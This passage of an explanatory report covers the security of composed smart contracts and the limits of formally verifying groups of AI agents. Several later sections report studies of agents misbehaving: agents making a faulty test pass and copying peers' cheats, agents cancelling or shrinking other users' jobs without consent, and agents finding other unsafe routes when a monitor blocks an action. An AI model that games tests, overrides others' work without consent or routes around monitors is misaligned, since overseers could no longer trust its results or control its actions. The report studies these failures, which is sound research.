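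- D is *observationally invariant*, which means that nothing the attacker does to the existing contracts changes what D sees when it calls them. They return the same values, send the same tokens and fail in the same cases.

A bet that reads the market maker's price is not observationally invariant, because any trade changes that price. The bet would be observationally invariant if it instead read a price feed that only the feed's owner can update, provided the owner is not the attacker. Others can pay to read such a feed, but reading it doesn't change the price.

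Against an attacker with limited money, observational invariance is not enough. The attacker must also be unable to get tokens from the existing contracts and pay them into D. Otherwise, those contracts could supply the tokens for an attack that the attacker could not afford alone.

A developer also needs to know whether the result still holds if an attacker sees the pending deployment of D and deploys another contract first. This can matter when a contract treats callers differently. Suppose D pays out if a lock is open, and the lock opens only for a contract C that doesn't exist yet. D is safe until someone deploys C with a function that anyone can call to open the lock.

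A contract is *sender-agnostic* if it behaves the same way whichever contract calls it. If D and everything it relies on are sender-agnostic, the unbounded verdict stays the same when someone deploys such contracts before D, because anything the attacker could do through them can also be done by calling D's dependencies directly. A proof over a fixed list of contracts can't give this kind of guarantee. But the condition is demanding. A bank or lender that records a separate balance for each caller does not meet it, because the same deposit from two callers changes two different entries.

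### Which compositions pass

Bartoletti and colleagues applied these results to simplified versions of common services. In the table, "yes" means non-interference holds for every state of the given form, and "no" means they found a state where it fails.

| New contract | What it relies on | Limited money | Unlimited money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange that uses an outside price | Any price source | No | No |
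| Exchange that uses an outside price | Feed that only its owner can change | No | Yes |
| Market maker | Nothing | No | Yes |
| Option, a bet on a price | A market maker's price | No | No |
| Option, a bet on a price | Feed that only its owner can change | Yes | Yes |
| Lending pool | A market maker's price and any interest-rate contract | No | No |
| Lending pool | Feed that only its owner can change, and a fixed interest formula | Disputed | Yes |
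| Trade routers and arbitrage contracts that hold no money | Any exchanges or lenders | Yes | Yes |

The entry is marked "disputed" because the paper's summary table and text disagree. The table lists the condition for limited money as holding, but that condition requires an absence of token flows, which the text says nothing guarantees.

A market maker can pass against an attacker with unlimited money and fail against a poorer one. Suppose a new market maker holds 4 of token B and 9 of token C, although the two tokens are worth the same elsewhere. It sells C too cheaply, but an attacker who has only token A cannot buy any. If an existing market maker lets her exchange 3 A for 2 B, she can then buy 3 C with the 2 B, and the new market maker loses 1. It fails against her because she could not cause this loss without the existing market maker. An attacker with unlimited money already has plenty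 of B, so she can cause the same loss with or without the existing market maker, and the new one passes.

"Secure" therefore means that other contracts don't increase the loss, not that the contract loses nothing. A lender that read Moonwell's mistaken price of $1.12 from a feed that attackers couldn't change would count as secure, because attackers could take the collateral by calling the lender alone. Developers still need a separate limit on L(D).

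The lending pool that relies on a market maker's price fails much as the bet does. In the paper's example, a borrower has collateral worth 200 ether and a debt of 120, and others may liquidate the loan if the collateral's value falls below 144. The attacker sells the collateral token to a small market maker, which cuts the price the pool uses to a quarter and the collateral's apparent value to 50. The attacker then repays the debt, takes the collateral and trades back to restore the price. The pool has received 120 and given up 200, a loss of 80. Using the owner's feed prevents this, but the pool's safety then depends on the owner.

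### What the framework leaves out

The model omits gas and consensus, and it describes contracts by how their functions behave, not by their bytecode. Some results also assume that a contract calls only itself or contracts deployed earlier, although Ethereum contracts can call each other in a cycle. The three conditions above don't need this assumption, but the result about an attacker who deploys a contract first does. That result would not cover a callback like the one in the attack on Curve's share price, where the pool pays a contract that the attacker deployed after the pool.

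The framework also holds every token's external price fixed during the attack. A composition that passes at one set of prices may fail at another, so a sharp market move can invalidate a result. Observational invariance avoids this problem because its definition doesn't use prices.

Local MEV counts harm as zero if it doesn't remove tokens from a contract. It would have shown no loss in November 2017, when a mistake in Parity, a shared wallet contract on Ethereum, froze its users' money. Bartoletti and colleagues suggest covering such cases by adapting liquidity, the property that someone can always withdraw the money.

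Finally, the framework assumes that no other transactions are waiting, so it does not cover *sandwich attacks*, in which an attacker sees someone's pending trade, trades just before it to worsen its price, and trades back just after. This simplification is reasonable for studying which losses come from composition, but a contract that passes the test may still expose its users to these attacks.

### Machine-checked limits and automatic attacks

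The proofs about non-interference are ordinary mathematical proofs, not checked by computer. Computer-checked work on MEV has begun with the narrower problem of calculating the MEV of individual contracts. *Certifying optimal MEV strategies with Lean* (Bartoletti, Marchesin and Zunino, 2025) defines MEV in about 7,000 lines of Lean and proves its exact value for two contracts, a gambling game and a market maker. The paper's model includes pending transactions.

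In one example, a market maker holds 6 units each of two tokens, A and B, which are worth 4 and 9 elsewhere. An attacker pays in 3 A, worth 12, and receives 2 B, worth 18, for a gain of 6. This is the most the attacker can gain if nobody else is waiting to trade. But suppose another user has a pending order to pay 3 A for at least 1 B. The attacker makes the same trade first, the user then receives only 1 B for her 3 A, and the attacker sells 1 B back for 3 A. The attacker ends up with a gain of 1 B, worth 9, which is the maximum in this case.

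Finding such a strategy is easier than proving that no better one exists. In the Lean method, the defender guesses an upper limit on how much an attacker can still gain in each state, then proves that no move earns the attacker more than the amount by which it lowers that limit. By induction, no sequence of moves can earn more than the limit for the starting state, just as an invariant covers every sequence of calls to the token contract. A strategy that earns the full amount shows that this limit is exact. Like the theory of lending protocols at the start of the report, the model allows fractional amounts of tokens, so it would miss a rounding loss like Balancer's.

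Attack-synthesis tools work on the easier side of the problem. *FlashSyn* (2022) searches for profitable flash-loan attacks by approximating how the contracts respond to different amounts, and refines the approximation when a test shows it is wrong. The researchers tried it on 12 services that had suffered such attacks. One was Harvest Finance, which relied on prices from Curve. Its attacker used borrowed dollar-pegged tokens to shift an exchange rate on Curve, made about $338,000 in one round, and then repeated the process.

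If such a tool finds a run that drains the contract, the composition is unsafe under every definition of security, so this result does not depend on which one is right. As with Neuroforger, a search that finds nothing does not rule out an attack.

### When secure systems are insecure together

Computer security researchers encountered a similar problem long before smart contracts. In papers from 1987 and 1988, Daryl McCullough showed that two systems that each protect secret information on their own can leak it when connected. In a simplified version of his example, systems A and B send each other a random number of secret messages, and A also receives secret messages from outside. At the end, each system publicly announces whether the total number of secret messages it has sent and received is odd or even.

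Neither announcement alone reveals anything about the messages a system received, because nobody else knows how many it sent. But once A and B are connected, every message between them counts in both totals, so the totals differ by the number of messages from outside. If A and B exchange 5 messages and 1 arrives from outside, A's total is 6 and B's is 5. A announces "even" and B announces "odd", so any observer can infer that at least one secret message came from outside.

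MEV non-interference has the same weakness. Bartoletti and colleagues show that an existing system can be non-interfering with each of two new contracts separately and still interfere with the pair. For example, suppose each new contract holds $10 and pays it to the first person who asks, but only if a switch in an older contract is on. Paying out turns the switch off, but anyone can turn it back on by calling the older contract.

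Each new contract passes the test on its own, because an attacker can take its $10 without touching the switch. If a developer deploys both, an attacker who may call only the new contracts can take $10 from one of them, but the switch is then off. An attacker who may also call the older contract can turn the switch back on and take all $20, so the pair fails the test.

McCullough's remedy was a stronger property, *restrictiveness*, which a connected system has whenever all its parts have it. A developer who relies on MEV non-interference should instead test all the new contracts as one group and repeat the test whenever the group changes, because even removing a contract from a group that passed can make the rest fail.

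## Why interactions between AI agents are harder to verify

MEV non-interference compares what an attacker can take from a contract with and without access to other contracts. Researchers can make that comparison because each contract has a fixed list of functions, and a function always does the same thing in the same state. An AI agent with a wallet has no such list, and it may act differently each time it faces the same state.

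Suppose a buyer's agent and a seller's agent agree that the seller will supply a dataset by Friday for $500. They put the money in an escrow contract, which pays the seller if the buyer's agent confirms delivery and otherwise refunds the buyer. Existing tools can prove that the contract does this, but not that the seller's agent will send the right data or that the buyer's agent will confirm when the data arrives.

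### A contract and an agent compared

| | Smart contract | AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| What determines its behaviour | Public code, often a few thousand bytes | Billions of learned numbers (weights), plus private instructions |
| Same input twice | Same result | Possibly a different result, because the model samples its output |
| Messages | Typed calls, such as an address and a whole number | Mostly ordinary language |
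| Changes over time | None, unless the contract has an upgrade mechanism | The provider can replace the model, and the operator the instructions, without telling anyone |
| Tools and partners | A known interface | Whatever the agent finds while it runs |

Publishing a model's weights would not make an agent as easy to verify as a contract, because nobody can identify which weights make the model pay what it owes. In the token contract, a reader can find the line that debits the sender and work out what happens if someone moves that line.

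Sampling turns a yes-or-no property into a probability. If an agent follows a rule in 99.9% of its steps and the errors are independent, it has only a 37% chance of completing 1,000 steps without a violation. Switching sampling off makes the output nearly repeatable, but a proof would still have to cover every way someone might word a request, because a small change in wording can change the answer.

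Ordinary language also makes the specification uncertain. "By Friday" does not specify a time zone, and the two agents may disagree about whether a dataset with missing rows counts as delivered. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 38 studies on specifying, verifying and controlling what agents do. On one benchmark, only 24.8% to 34.2% of language models' translations from ordinary language into a formal planning language had the right meaning. The review rates the evidence for most of its main findings as very uncertain, so later studies may give quite different figures. It also found no approach that was sound, complete, scalable and faithful to the intended meaning while leaving the agent useful.

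Silent updates matter because a test result applies only to the version tested. Researchers can often request a dated version of a model and keep using it, but the other party to a deal usually can't check which version it is dealing with.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a standard for connecting agents to tools, and Agent2Agent (A2A) is a standard that lets agents discover each other and delegate work. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (Albayaydh and Zhao, 2026) points out that these standards govern how messages travel and how agents find each other, but do not ensure that a negotiation has a fair or efficient result.

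They tested this with a sealed-bid auction in which the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid. The best policy is to bid exactly what the item is worth to you. If it is worth $100 and a rival bids $97, a bid of $95 misses a gain of $3, while bids of $98 and $100 both win the item for $97. In 30 trials per model, one model bid its exact value every time and the other did so once, although its bids were usually close. The item still always went to the bidder who valued it most. The proof that bidding the exact value is the best policy applies to both models, but it doesn't guarantee that a model will bid that way.

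### What can be proved about a neural network

A neural network is also a mathematical object, so we can try to prove properties of the network itself. Many networks combine multiplication and addition with a function, max(0, x), that replaces negative numbers with zero. A verification tool takes a range of inputs and computes the range of outputs they can produce.

Suppose a tiny network computes max(0, x) + max(0, −x), with x between −1 and 1. Each part lies between 0 and 1, so a quick calculation bounds the sum by 2. The true maximum is 1, because the two parts are never both positive. To find this, a verification tool has to treat x ≥ 0 and x < 0 as separate cases. With 300 such units there may be 2^300 combinations, or about 10^90, so tools split into cases only where they must and use rough bounds elsewhere.

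In 2017, Guy Katz and colleagues used a solver called Reluplex to verify prototype neural networks for avoiding aircraft collisions, each with 300 units. For example, they proved that one network always advises a strong right turn when another aircraft is near and approaching from the left. Later tools have proved claims about image classifiers with more than 100 million weights, but these claims are much weaker, such as that a very small change to one particular picture does not change its label. Researchers have proved similar claims about small transformers, the type of network behind language models, but the large models that run today's agents have hundreds of billions of weights or more.

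Besides size, another problem is stating the property to be proved. The claim about aircraft is a formula over a few numbers, such as distance and angle. "The agent honours its agreements" would need a formula that defines which conversations create an agreement and which later actions fulfil it. Fulfilment also depends on things outside the network, such as whether a server accepts the file. Some narrower properties, such as a cap on each payment, can be stated exactly, but a runtime monitor can enforce those without a proof about the weights.

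### Orderings multiply

Checking several agents together would be difficult even with an exact model of each one. A blockchain transaction finishes before the next one starts, but agents usually have no such rule, so one may read a message while another is halfway through a purchase.

If two agents each take ten steps, the steps can occur in 184,756 different orders. For three agents the number is

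30! / (10! × 10! × 10!) = 5,550,996,791,340

or about 5.55 trillion. A program that checked a million orders a second would need 64 days, and a fourth agent would multiply the number by about 850 million.

Model checkers avoid much of this work by merging orders that lead to the same state. If the state depends only on how many steps each of the three agents has taken, there are only 11 × 11 × 11 = 1,331 states. But a language-model agent keeps a transcript of what it has seen, and its next action can depend on any part of that transcript. Two orders that produce different transcripts therefore lead to different states, and the checker has to follow both.

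### What a group can force

Many questions about agents concern what some of them can achieve whatever the others do, such as whether the buyer can always get either the data or a refund. *Alternating-Time Temporal Logic* (Alur, Henzinger and Kupferman) introduced ATL, a language for such questions. The formula ⟨⟨A⟩⟩φ means that the group A has a strategy that makes φ true however everyone else acts. ATL can therefore express liquidity, which the usual Solidity verifiers cannot state. A contract is liquid if, in every state it can reach, the user has a strategy that guarantees they eventually get the money.

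If every agent can see the whole state, a simple procedure answers such questions:

1. Mark every state in which the goal already holds.
2. Mark any other state in which the group has a combination of moves that leads to a marked state, whatever the others do.
3. Repeat the second step until it adds nothing new. The group can force the goal from exactly the marked states.

For the contract whose owner can freeze it, the procedure never marks the frozen states, so liquidity fails. Alur and colleagues show that the procedure's running time grows linearly with the size of the model and the length of the formula. But the model usually grows exponentially with the number of variables.

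ATL also suits systems made of parts, because a component that can reach a goal whatever its surroundings do can still reach it inside a larger system. This holds only if the component's model includes everything its surroundings could do to it. The lenders that relied on Curve's price made this kind of assumption, and it failed.

Real agents do not see the whole state. Suppose one agent books the flight to a conference and another books the hotel, and only the first learns whether the conference has been cancelled. If both knew, they could guarantee a good result by making both bookings if the conference is on and neither if it is cancelled. But the second agent can't tell the two cases apart, so its strategy must choose the same action in both, and that action will be wrong in one of them. No pair of strategies can guarantee a good result unless the first agent can send the second a message.

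No algorithm can solve the general problem when agents have limited information of this kind and remember everything they have seen. Alur and colleagues stated this result in 2002, citing an unpublished proof by Mihalis Yannakakis. *Model-checking ATL under Imperfect Information and Perfect Recall Semantics is Undecidable* (Dima and Ţiplea, 2011) gives a full proof. The proof turns any program into a game with three agents, in which agents 1 and 2 try to keep the game out of an error state forever. These two agents can succeed exactly when the program never halts. An algorithm that could determine whether they can succeed in any such game could therefore determine whether any program halts, which Turing showed to be impossible.

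The game has a fixed, finite number of states, while a program can use unlimited memory. The proof represents this memory through what the agents don't know. Agent 3 makes choices that the other two see only in part, so many histories are possible at any moment. Each possible history stands for one cell of the program's memory or for the gap between two cells. These histories form a row in which agent 2 cannot tell the first from the second, agent 1 cannot tell the second from the third, and so on, alternating between the two agents. An agent must act the same way in histories that look the same to it, so the correct move for one cell forces a move in its neighbour. This passes the program's current position along the row, and any wrong move leads to the error state. Dima and Ţiplea note that the strategies in their proof are easy to compute, so the difficulty comes mainly from the limited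 information.

This does not prevent anyone from proving that a particular group of agents is safe. It rules out one algorithm that gives the right answer for every group. Several restrictions make such an algorithm possible again:

- *Full information.* If every agent sees everything, the marking procedure works. Competing agents would have to reveal their private instructions and prices.
- *One agent at a time.* Alur and colleagues show that an algorithm can decide what a single agent can force with limited information, although this may take exponential time. It doesn't cover agents that have to coordinate.
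- *Limited memory.* Vester (2013), in *Alternating-time temporal logic with finite-memory strategies*, shows that the problem is decidable if each agent's memory has a fixed bound. If memory must be finite but can be of any size, it is undecidable for three or more agents.
- *Ranked views.* Berthon, Maubert and Murano (2018), in *Decidability results for ATL\*, with imperfect information and perfect recall*, show that agents can keep perfect memory if their observations form a hierarchy, in which each agent sees everything that those below it see. The game that Dima and Ţiplea built has no such ranking, because agents 1 and 2 each see something that the other cannot.

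Language-model agents have limited memory, since a model can read only so much text at once, so the question is decidable for them in principle. This is little help in practice, because with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens (the units of text that a model reads), a transcript of 1,000 tokens can take 10^5,000 different forms. Ranked views are more useful to designers, because a company could let a coordinating agent read everything its subordinates read, but rival companies are unlikely to agree to this for their agents.

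### Any number of participants

The results so far assume a known number of agents. In an open market, more can join at any time, so a useful proof has to cover every number of agents. *Limits for automatic verification of finite-state concurrent systems* (Apt and Kozen, 1986) proves that no algorithm can do this in general, even if each agent is a machine with finitely many states.

*Decidability in Parameterized Verification*, by Bloem, Jacobs and colleagues, explains how such proofs usually work. One participant acts as the controller of a simple computer whose memory consists of two counters. The others store the counters' values, for instance by each holding one unit. With n helpers, the system can imitate n steps of the computer. If the computer halts after 1,001 steps, a system with 1,000 helpers may run without error, while one with 1,001 fails. A computer with two counters can run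 any program, so checking systems of every size would again mean deciding whether programs halt.

Whether an algorithm exists depends on how participants communicate:

| Form of communication | Can an algorithm check every size? |
|---|---|
| Passing a token without content around a ring | Yes, by checking a few small rings |
| Passing a token that carries a value around a ring | Not in general |
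| Meeting in pairs | Yes |
| Broadcasting to everyone | Yes for "a bad state never occurs", no for "a good state keeps recurring" |
| Acting only if some other participant is in a given state | Yes, up to a size that depends on the number of states |

The entries assume properties of individual runs, since more complex properties can be undecidable even for pairs. For the ring without content, a property that holds for all rings up to a certain size, the *cutoff*, also holds for every larger ring. This cutoff is between 2 and 5 participants, depending on the property. In the last row, the cutoff is the number of states per participant plus two, so a protocol with six states per participant needs checking only up to eight participants.

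A token without content is enough for taking turns, such as passing around the right to edit a file, but it can't carry a price. Agents that negotiate also have far more internal states than these methods can handle, and they may run on different models, whereas the results apply only to copies of a few known designs. Developers can still apply the results to the simple protocol that decides whose turn it is, leaving message content out of the formal model.

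### Agents that read each other's source

Some of these difficulties would disappear if agents could read and understand each other's code. In the *prisoner's dilemma*, two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. Suppose each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, that player gets 5 and the other gets 0. Each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, so both end up with 1.

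Moshe Tennenholtz showed in *Program Equilibrium* (2004) that this changes, even without a court, a reputation or a second round, if each player submits a program that can read the other's. Suppose both submit a program that cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own and defects otherwise. Both players get 3. If one switches to any other program, the opponent's program defects and the player who switched gets at most 1, so neither has a reason to switch.

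A smart contract can do almost the same, because it can read a fingerprint of another contract's code and refuse to deal with it if the fingerprint is unfamiliar. The method is fragile, because an extra space in the text prevents cooperation even if the two programs behave identically.

*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014), by Mihaly Barasz, Paul Christiano and colleagues, replaces the comparison of texts with a search for proofs. Their program FairBot cooperates if it can prove that the other program will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects. It might seem that two FairBots would wait for each other for ever, or both give up. In fact they cooperate, because of a result in logic called Löb's theorem. If a formal system can prove "if P is provable, then P is true", the theorem states that it can also prove P. Let P be the claim that both FairBots cooperate:

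1. Suppose P is provable. Then each FairBot, which searches all proofs, finds that the other will cooperate.
2. So each cooperates, which makes P true.
3. The system can carry out this argument itself, so it proves "if P is provable, then P is true".
4. By Löb's theorem, it proves P. Both FairBots find that proof and cooperate.

The two programs can have different text and search for proofs in different orders. If the proof system is sound, nobody can exploit a FairBot, because it cooperates only after proving that the other side will too. The original version has unlimited time to search, but Andrew Critch later proved a similar result for programs whose search limit is large enough.

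Language-model agents meet almost none of the conditions this argument requires. Their operators usually keep the weights and instructions secret, and an agent that receives a copy often can't confirm that its partner is running it. Even if it could, no known method could prove from the copy that the partner will cooperate. FairBot, by definition, cooperates if it finds such a proof, but a language model could read a valid proof and still defect. Two agents can instead put deposits in a contract that both have checked, which makes breaking the agreement expensive, but this works only for conditions the contract can observe.

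### Whether one agent's behaviour predicts a group's

Because proofs about agents are hard to get, developers rely on tests, usually of one model at a time. Even accurate tests of this kind can be misleading about how a group will behave. Suppose a model chooses service A two-thirds of the time and service B otherwise, and a group of nine copies succeeds only if at least six choose A and at least two choose B. If the copies choose independently, about 51% of groups succeed. If all the copies in a group make the same choice, no group succeeds, although each copy still chooses A two-thirds of the time.

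*Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) reports an experiment with this success condition, in which 24 groups of nine agents received prompts with added numbers. All agents in a group saw the same number in one version and different numbers in the other, but the full set of prompts was the same in both versions. The number of requests for A hardly changed (160 and 158 out of 216), but with different numbers, the choices within groups were mixed enough for nine groups to finish all their jobs.

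Copies of one model are likely to react similarly to the same news. *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (2026) reports that a shared traffic warning led agents to avoid the less crowded road. In one condition with both people and agents, journeys averaged 44 minutes for people and 80 minutes for agents.

#### Cheating that spreads

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, counting an agent once for each round it worked. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test, which every correct solution failed. The instructions forbade special code for particular test inputs and told agents to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. An agent cheated if it made the faulty test pass, for example by returning the wrong answer that the test required.

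When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, agents could open a record of their teammates' earlier code, which showed whether each submission had passed the tests. Of the agents that saw a cheat that had passed, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. All the agents had the same weights and the same rule against cheating.

Removing the approval helped only partly. When the record showed that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheat, copying fell from 96% to 68%. In another experiment, an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw the cheat still cheated. Vaid suggests that an accepted cheat gives other agents permission and shows them how to pass the test, and that rejecting it removes only the permission.

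Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents. Each network had one planted cheater, and every agent saw the code of six neighbours. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Within three rounds, overall cheating rose from 11% to 30%, but only to 12% where honest agents posted warnings. The cheating did not carry over to the networks' second problem, on which all 3,055 agents followed the rule.

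Most of the experiments used a single model, gpt-5.6-luna, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of them. Teams also produced their own cheats, and 33% of agents cheated in the first round, but Vaid traced this to one sentence in the instructions, which said that code passing the visible tests is accepted. Lone agents given that sentence cheated in 30 of 68 cases. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied a cheat, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. So cheating does not always spread, but it can spread even among agents that rarely cheat alone. In assume-guarantee terms, the 7% figure depends on what an agent reads, and its teammates can change that.

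#### Problems that nobody owns

A team of agents can also do worse without any of them breaking a rule. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared a single coding agent with a team of one manager and eight coders, all running on the same Claude model. One task was to build a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program had to catch at least 95% of cases and cost at most $1,000 per patient on average.

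No program could both catch 95% of sepsis cases and stay within the $100,000 budget. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so catching 95% meant treating at least 27 people at $4,000 each, for a total of at least $108,000. The agents therefore had to choose between safety and cost, and the researchers measured how their choice changed when they worked as a team.

| Model | Change in share of sepsis cases caught, team compared with single agent |
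|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | −59 percentage points |
| Opus 4.7 | −36 |
| Opus 4.6 | −35 |
| Opus 4.1 | about −5 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | about −1 |

With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the team's program missed about 16 more of the 28 patients than the single agent's program did. But on a second task, a news recommender that had to limit misinformation, the same model had the smallest gap between team and single agent, at 3 points compared with 12 to 17 for the other models. A developer could not have predicted either result from how the model behaved when working alone, or used one result to predict the other.

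Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap on the sepsis task to *diffusion of responsibility*. The manager gave each coder one module, and teams ran the complete program on real data less often than single agents did. When teams found that the program missed patients, they were also less likely to fix it. In a statistical analysis, differences in testing, discovering and fixing problems accounted for 84% of the single agent's advantage. The analysis relied on another language model to classify these behaviours from the transcripts, and the explanation fits the recommender task less well.

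Peer review and a group chat did not reliably close the gap. The most reliable remedy was to write a safety specification for the whole system and make one coder responsible for meeting it, with permission to change any module. As with smart contracts, someone has to state a property of the whole system and check it.

#### Agents that work for different people

Unlike members of a coding team, agents that act for different users may not share a goal. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) studied such agents when they draw on the same limited resource. The study tested up to five models in 77 scenarios and compared teams in which each user had their own agent to a single coordinator that served everyone. The figures below are for teams whose agents could exchange messages.

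| Setting and measure | Model | Team | Coordinator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared computing budget: share of the best possible value | Claude Opus 5 | 30% | 64% |
| | Claude Sonnet 5 | 12% | 32% |
| Queue for merging code: share of the best possible value | Claude Opus 5 | 81% | 92% |
| | Claude Sonnet 5 | 78% | 93% |
| Clinic, with patients' details spread over several calls: urgent patients booked in time and displaced patients rebooked | Claude Opus 5 | 70% | 85% |
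| | GPT-5.6-sol | 57% | 93% |

In the computing task, agents in larger teams left more of the work to others. As teams grew from 4 to 16 agents, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66% to 10%. Some other models' agents stopped or shrank other users' jobs without asking, between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run. Runs with such interference usually had better total results, so "the group gets the most value from the budget" can conflict with "no agent cancels another user's job without consent". The result of verification therefore depends heavily on which property someone chooses to check.

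The comparison with a coordinator is somewhat unequal, because the coordinator receives everyone's information in one place. But in 57% of the cases where Opus 5's clinic team failed a patient whose details came in several calls, the agent handling the patient already had all the relevant facts. Instructions to book urgent patients the same day, act on information from other callers and finish the booking before ending the call raised the team's success rate across all the clinic scenarios from 70.5% to 95.3%, above the coordinator's 84.3%.

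In a fourth setting, personal assistants arranged a shared food order or trip, and one user had a specific request, such as ordering only a side dish. The agent that placed the order had almost always been sent the request, but the request entered its context before it committed in only 47–67% of runs. Paliskara and colleagues reran failed cases with a check that blocked checkout until the agent had read all its messages. Opus 5's teams honoured the request in 73% of these reruns, compared with 46% in reruns without the check.

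The check enforces an exact rule about the order of events, that no checkout can happen while a message is unread. A model checker can handle this rule without any description of the language model. The check can't ensure that the agent does what the message asks, and about a quarter of the reruns still failed.

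## What has been proved about agents that work together

A proof can show that a group of AI agents has a property whatever choices the agents make within the rules, without describing the language models inside them. Researchers have used this approach to prove limits on which agents can use a shared resource and on how much money agents can spend. Verification tools for smart contracts take a similar approach when they assume that unknown contracts may do anything.

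### Verifying the rules of coordination

Xia, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TraceFix*, had Claude Opus 4.6 write coordination protocols, the rules on who may send which message or take which shared resource, and when. A model checker then looked for mistakes. The process has six steps:

1. From a task description in ordinary language, Claude writes a *topology*, which lists the agents, the resources they share and the channels between them. Each channel runs from one agent to another and allows only certain message labels, such as "submit" or "revise". Most resources are *locks*, which only one agent can hold at a time.
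2. Claude writes a process for each agent in PlusCal, a notation that looks like ordinary code and translates automatically into TLA+.
3. TLC, the model checker for TLA+, searches the reachable states for a violation.
4. If TLC finds one, it returns the steps that lead to it, and Claude revises the processes.
5. When TLC finds no violation, TraceFix copies each agent's process into that agent's prompt.
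6. While the agents work, a runtime monitor rejects any use of a channel, label or lock that the topology does not allow.

PlusCal has an either/or statement for decisions. If a reviewer can approve a draft or ask for changes, TLC checks both options, in combination with every action the other agents might take. The result therefore does not depend on how likely the language model is to choose either option.

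TLC checks that no two agents hold the same lock, that no agent finishes while holding one, and that no message is left unread when all agents have finished. It also checks for *deadlock*, a state in which some agents have not finished but none can take another step.

One of the flawed protocols involved a developer and a test runner that both needed a code repository and a build server. In simplified form:

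```
Developer:  acquire(Repo);   acquire(Build);  work;  release both
Runner:     acquire(Build);  acquire(Repo);   work;  release both
```

Suppose the developer takes Repo and the runner then takes Build. The developer waits for Build, the runner waits for Repo, and neither releases its lock. Each agent can hold no locks, one lock or both, or have finished, which makes 16 combinations. The locks rule out three of these, and TLC would visit the other 13, only one of which is a deadlock. A test run reaches the deadlock only if one agent takes its first lock after the other has taken its first but before it takes its second. That may rarely happen in testing, but an exhaustive search always finds the deadlock.

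If both agents had to take Repo first, whichever got it could also take Build. The system would then have 12 reachable states and no deadlock. Claude's repair was simpler: the developer used only Repo and the runner used only Build.

Messages caused more trouble than locks. In a task where seven agents wrote a survey paper, the data analyst stopped after answering each researcher's first request. When the reviewer asked one researcher for changes, the researcher sent the analyst a second request, but the analyst had already stopped. The reviewer then waited for the researcher, and the editor waited for the reviewer. TLC found this deadlock in a run of 97 steps. After two repairs, it searched 7.7 million states without finding a violation.

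### Results on 48 tasks

Xia and colleagues tested TraceFix on 48 tasks of their own design, most with three to seven agents. TLC accepted Claude's first protocol for 30 of them (62.5%) and accepted the rest after at most four repairs. The first protocol passed for 14 of the 16 easy tasks but only 4 of the 16 hard ones. It passed for all nine tasks that used only locks.

To find out whether the protocols helped real agents, the researchers ran each task in four ways, with two small OpenAI models and with zero, one or two deliberate faults. Three repetitions of each combination made 3,456 runs. The results for the stronger model, gpt-5-mini, were:

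| How the agents ran | Average share of objectives met | Runs that met every objective | Runs ending in deadlock or livelock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verified protocol, with the monitor | 89.4% | 81.5% | 8.8% |
| Same tools and protocol-based prompts, without topology checks | 86.2% | 69.7% | 21.1% |
| A mediator program handled all locks and messages | 78.4% | 44.7% | 4.5% |
| Shared chat room only | 75.0% | 29.3% | 32.6% |

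In a *livelock*, agents keep acting but make no progress. The mediator prevented the most deadlocks, but it could not adapt when a tool failed, so fewer than half of its runs met every objective. With the weaker gpt-5-nano, the average share of objectives met fell by about 15 percentage points for the monitored and mediated agents and by 30 to 36 points for the others. Enforcement therefore matters more for weaker models, and today's stronger models would probably gain less from it.

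The table does not isolate the effect of verification, because the ways of running the agents differ in several respects. In a separate experiment with 15 tasks and 270 runs, all the agents had the same monitor, but half the runs used a protocol that had passed TLC and half used one that had failed it. Deadlock or livelock occurred in 31.1% of the runs with protocols that had failed and 14.1% of the runs with protocols that had passed. The difference was largest when the researchers introduced faults.

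The task with the developer and the test runner was run only nine times with each version of the protocol. No run deadlocked, although the faulty version made it possible. The faulty version still did worse, meeting 70.8% of objectives with two faults, compared with 100% for the verified one.

### Why agents still got stuck

TLC checks the full sequence of steps in each process, but the monitor checks only whether an agent may use a given channel, label or lock. If a verified protocol requires both agents to take Repo first and the runner takes Build first, the monitor allows it because the runner is permitted to use Build. The deadlock that the proof ruled out can then happen again. The proof applies only to agents that follow their processes, which they are instructed to do only by a prompt. Xia and colleagues suggest having the monitor also track which step each agent has reached.

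TLC does not check that the work ever finishes. A reviewer could ask for changes forever, which the researchers treat as legitimate behaviour. The search also allowed at most three waiting messages per channel. The researchers repeated the search for five hard tasks with limits of three, five and seven messages. Four tasks passed at all three limits, and the fifth ran out of time at each one.

When a search took too long, Claude sometimes simplified how the protocol handled choices and retries, so the proof no longer covered everything in the original task. Certora's simplified version of Balancer's calculations had a similar drawback.

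TLC also does not check the quality of the agents' work. Agents could write a survey paper full of invented results and still satisfy every property, as long as they released their locks and read their messages.

### Checks on control loops and negotiations

*AgentVerify* (Fang, 2026) applies model checking to the structure of a single agent instead of a group. Its specifications cover memory, tool calls and the points where a person has to be involved. A rule in temporal logic, which describes the order of events, can require, for example, that an agent never send a payment before a person has approved it. Dantas and colleagues rate this work at high risk of bias, a category that includes early papers with thin or unquantified evaluations.

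In a review last updated in August 2026, Dantas and colleagues found no system that formally guarantees safety for an agent's whole task. Checking one action at a time is not enough. In one test of agents that carry out transactions, a monitor blocked 94% of unsafe actions, but the agents often found another unsafe route, and in most settings they completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly. The reviewers note that this result comes from a single, unreplicated study.

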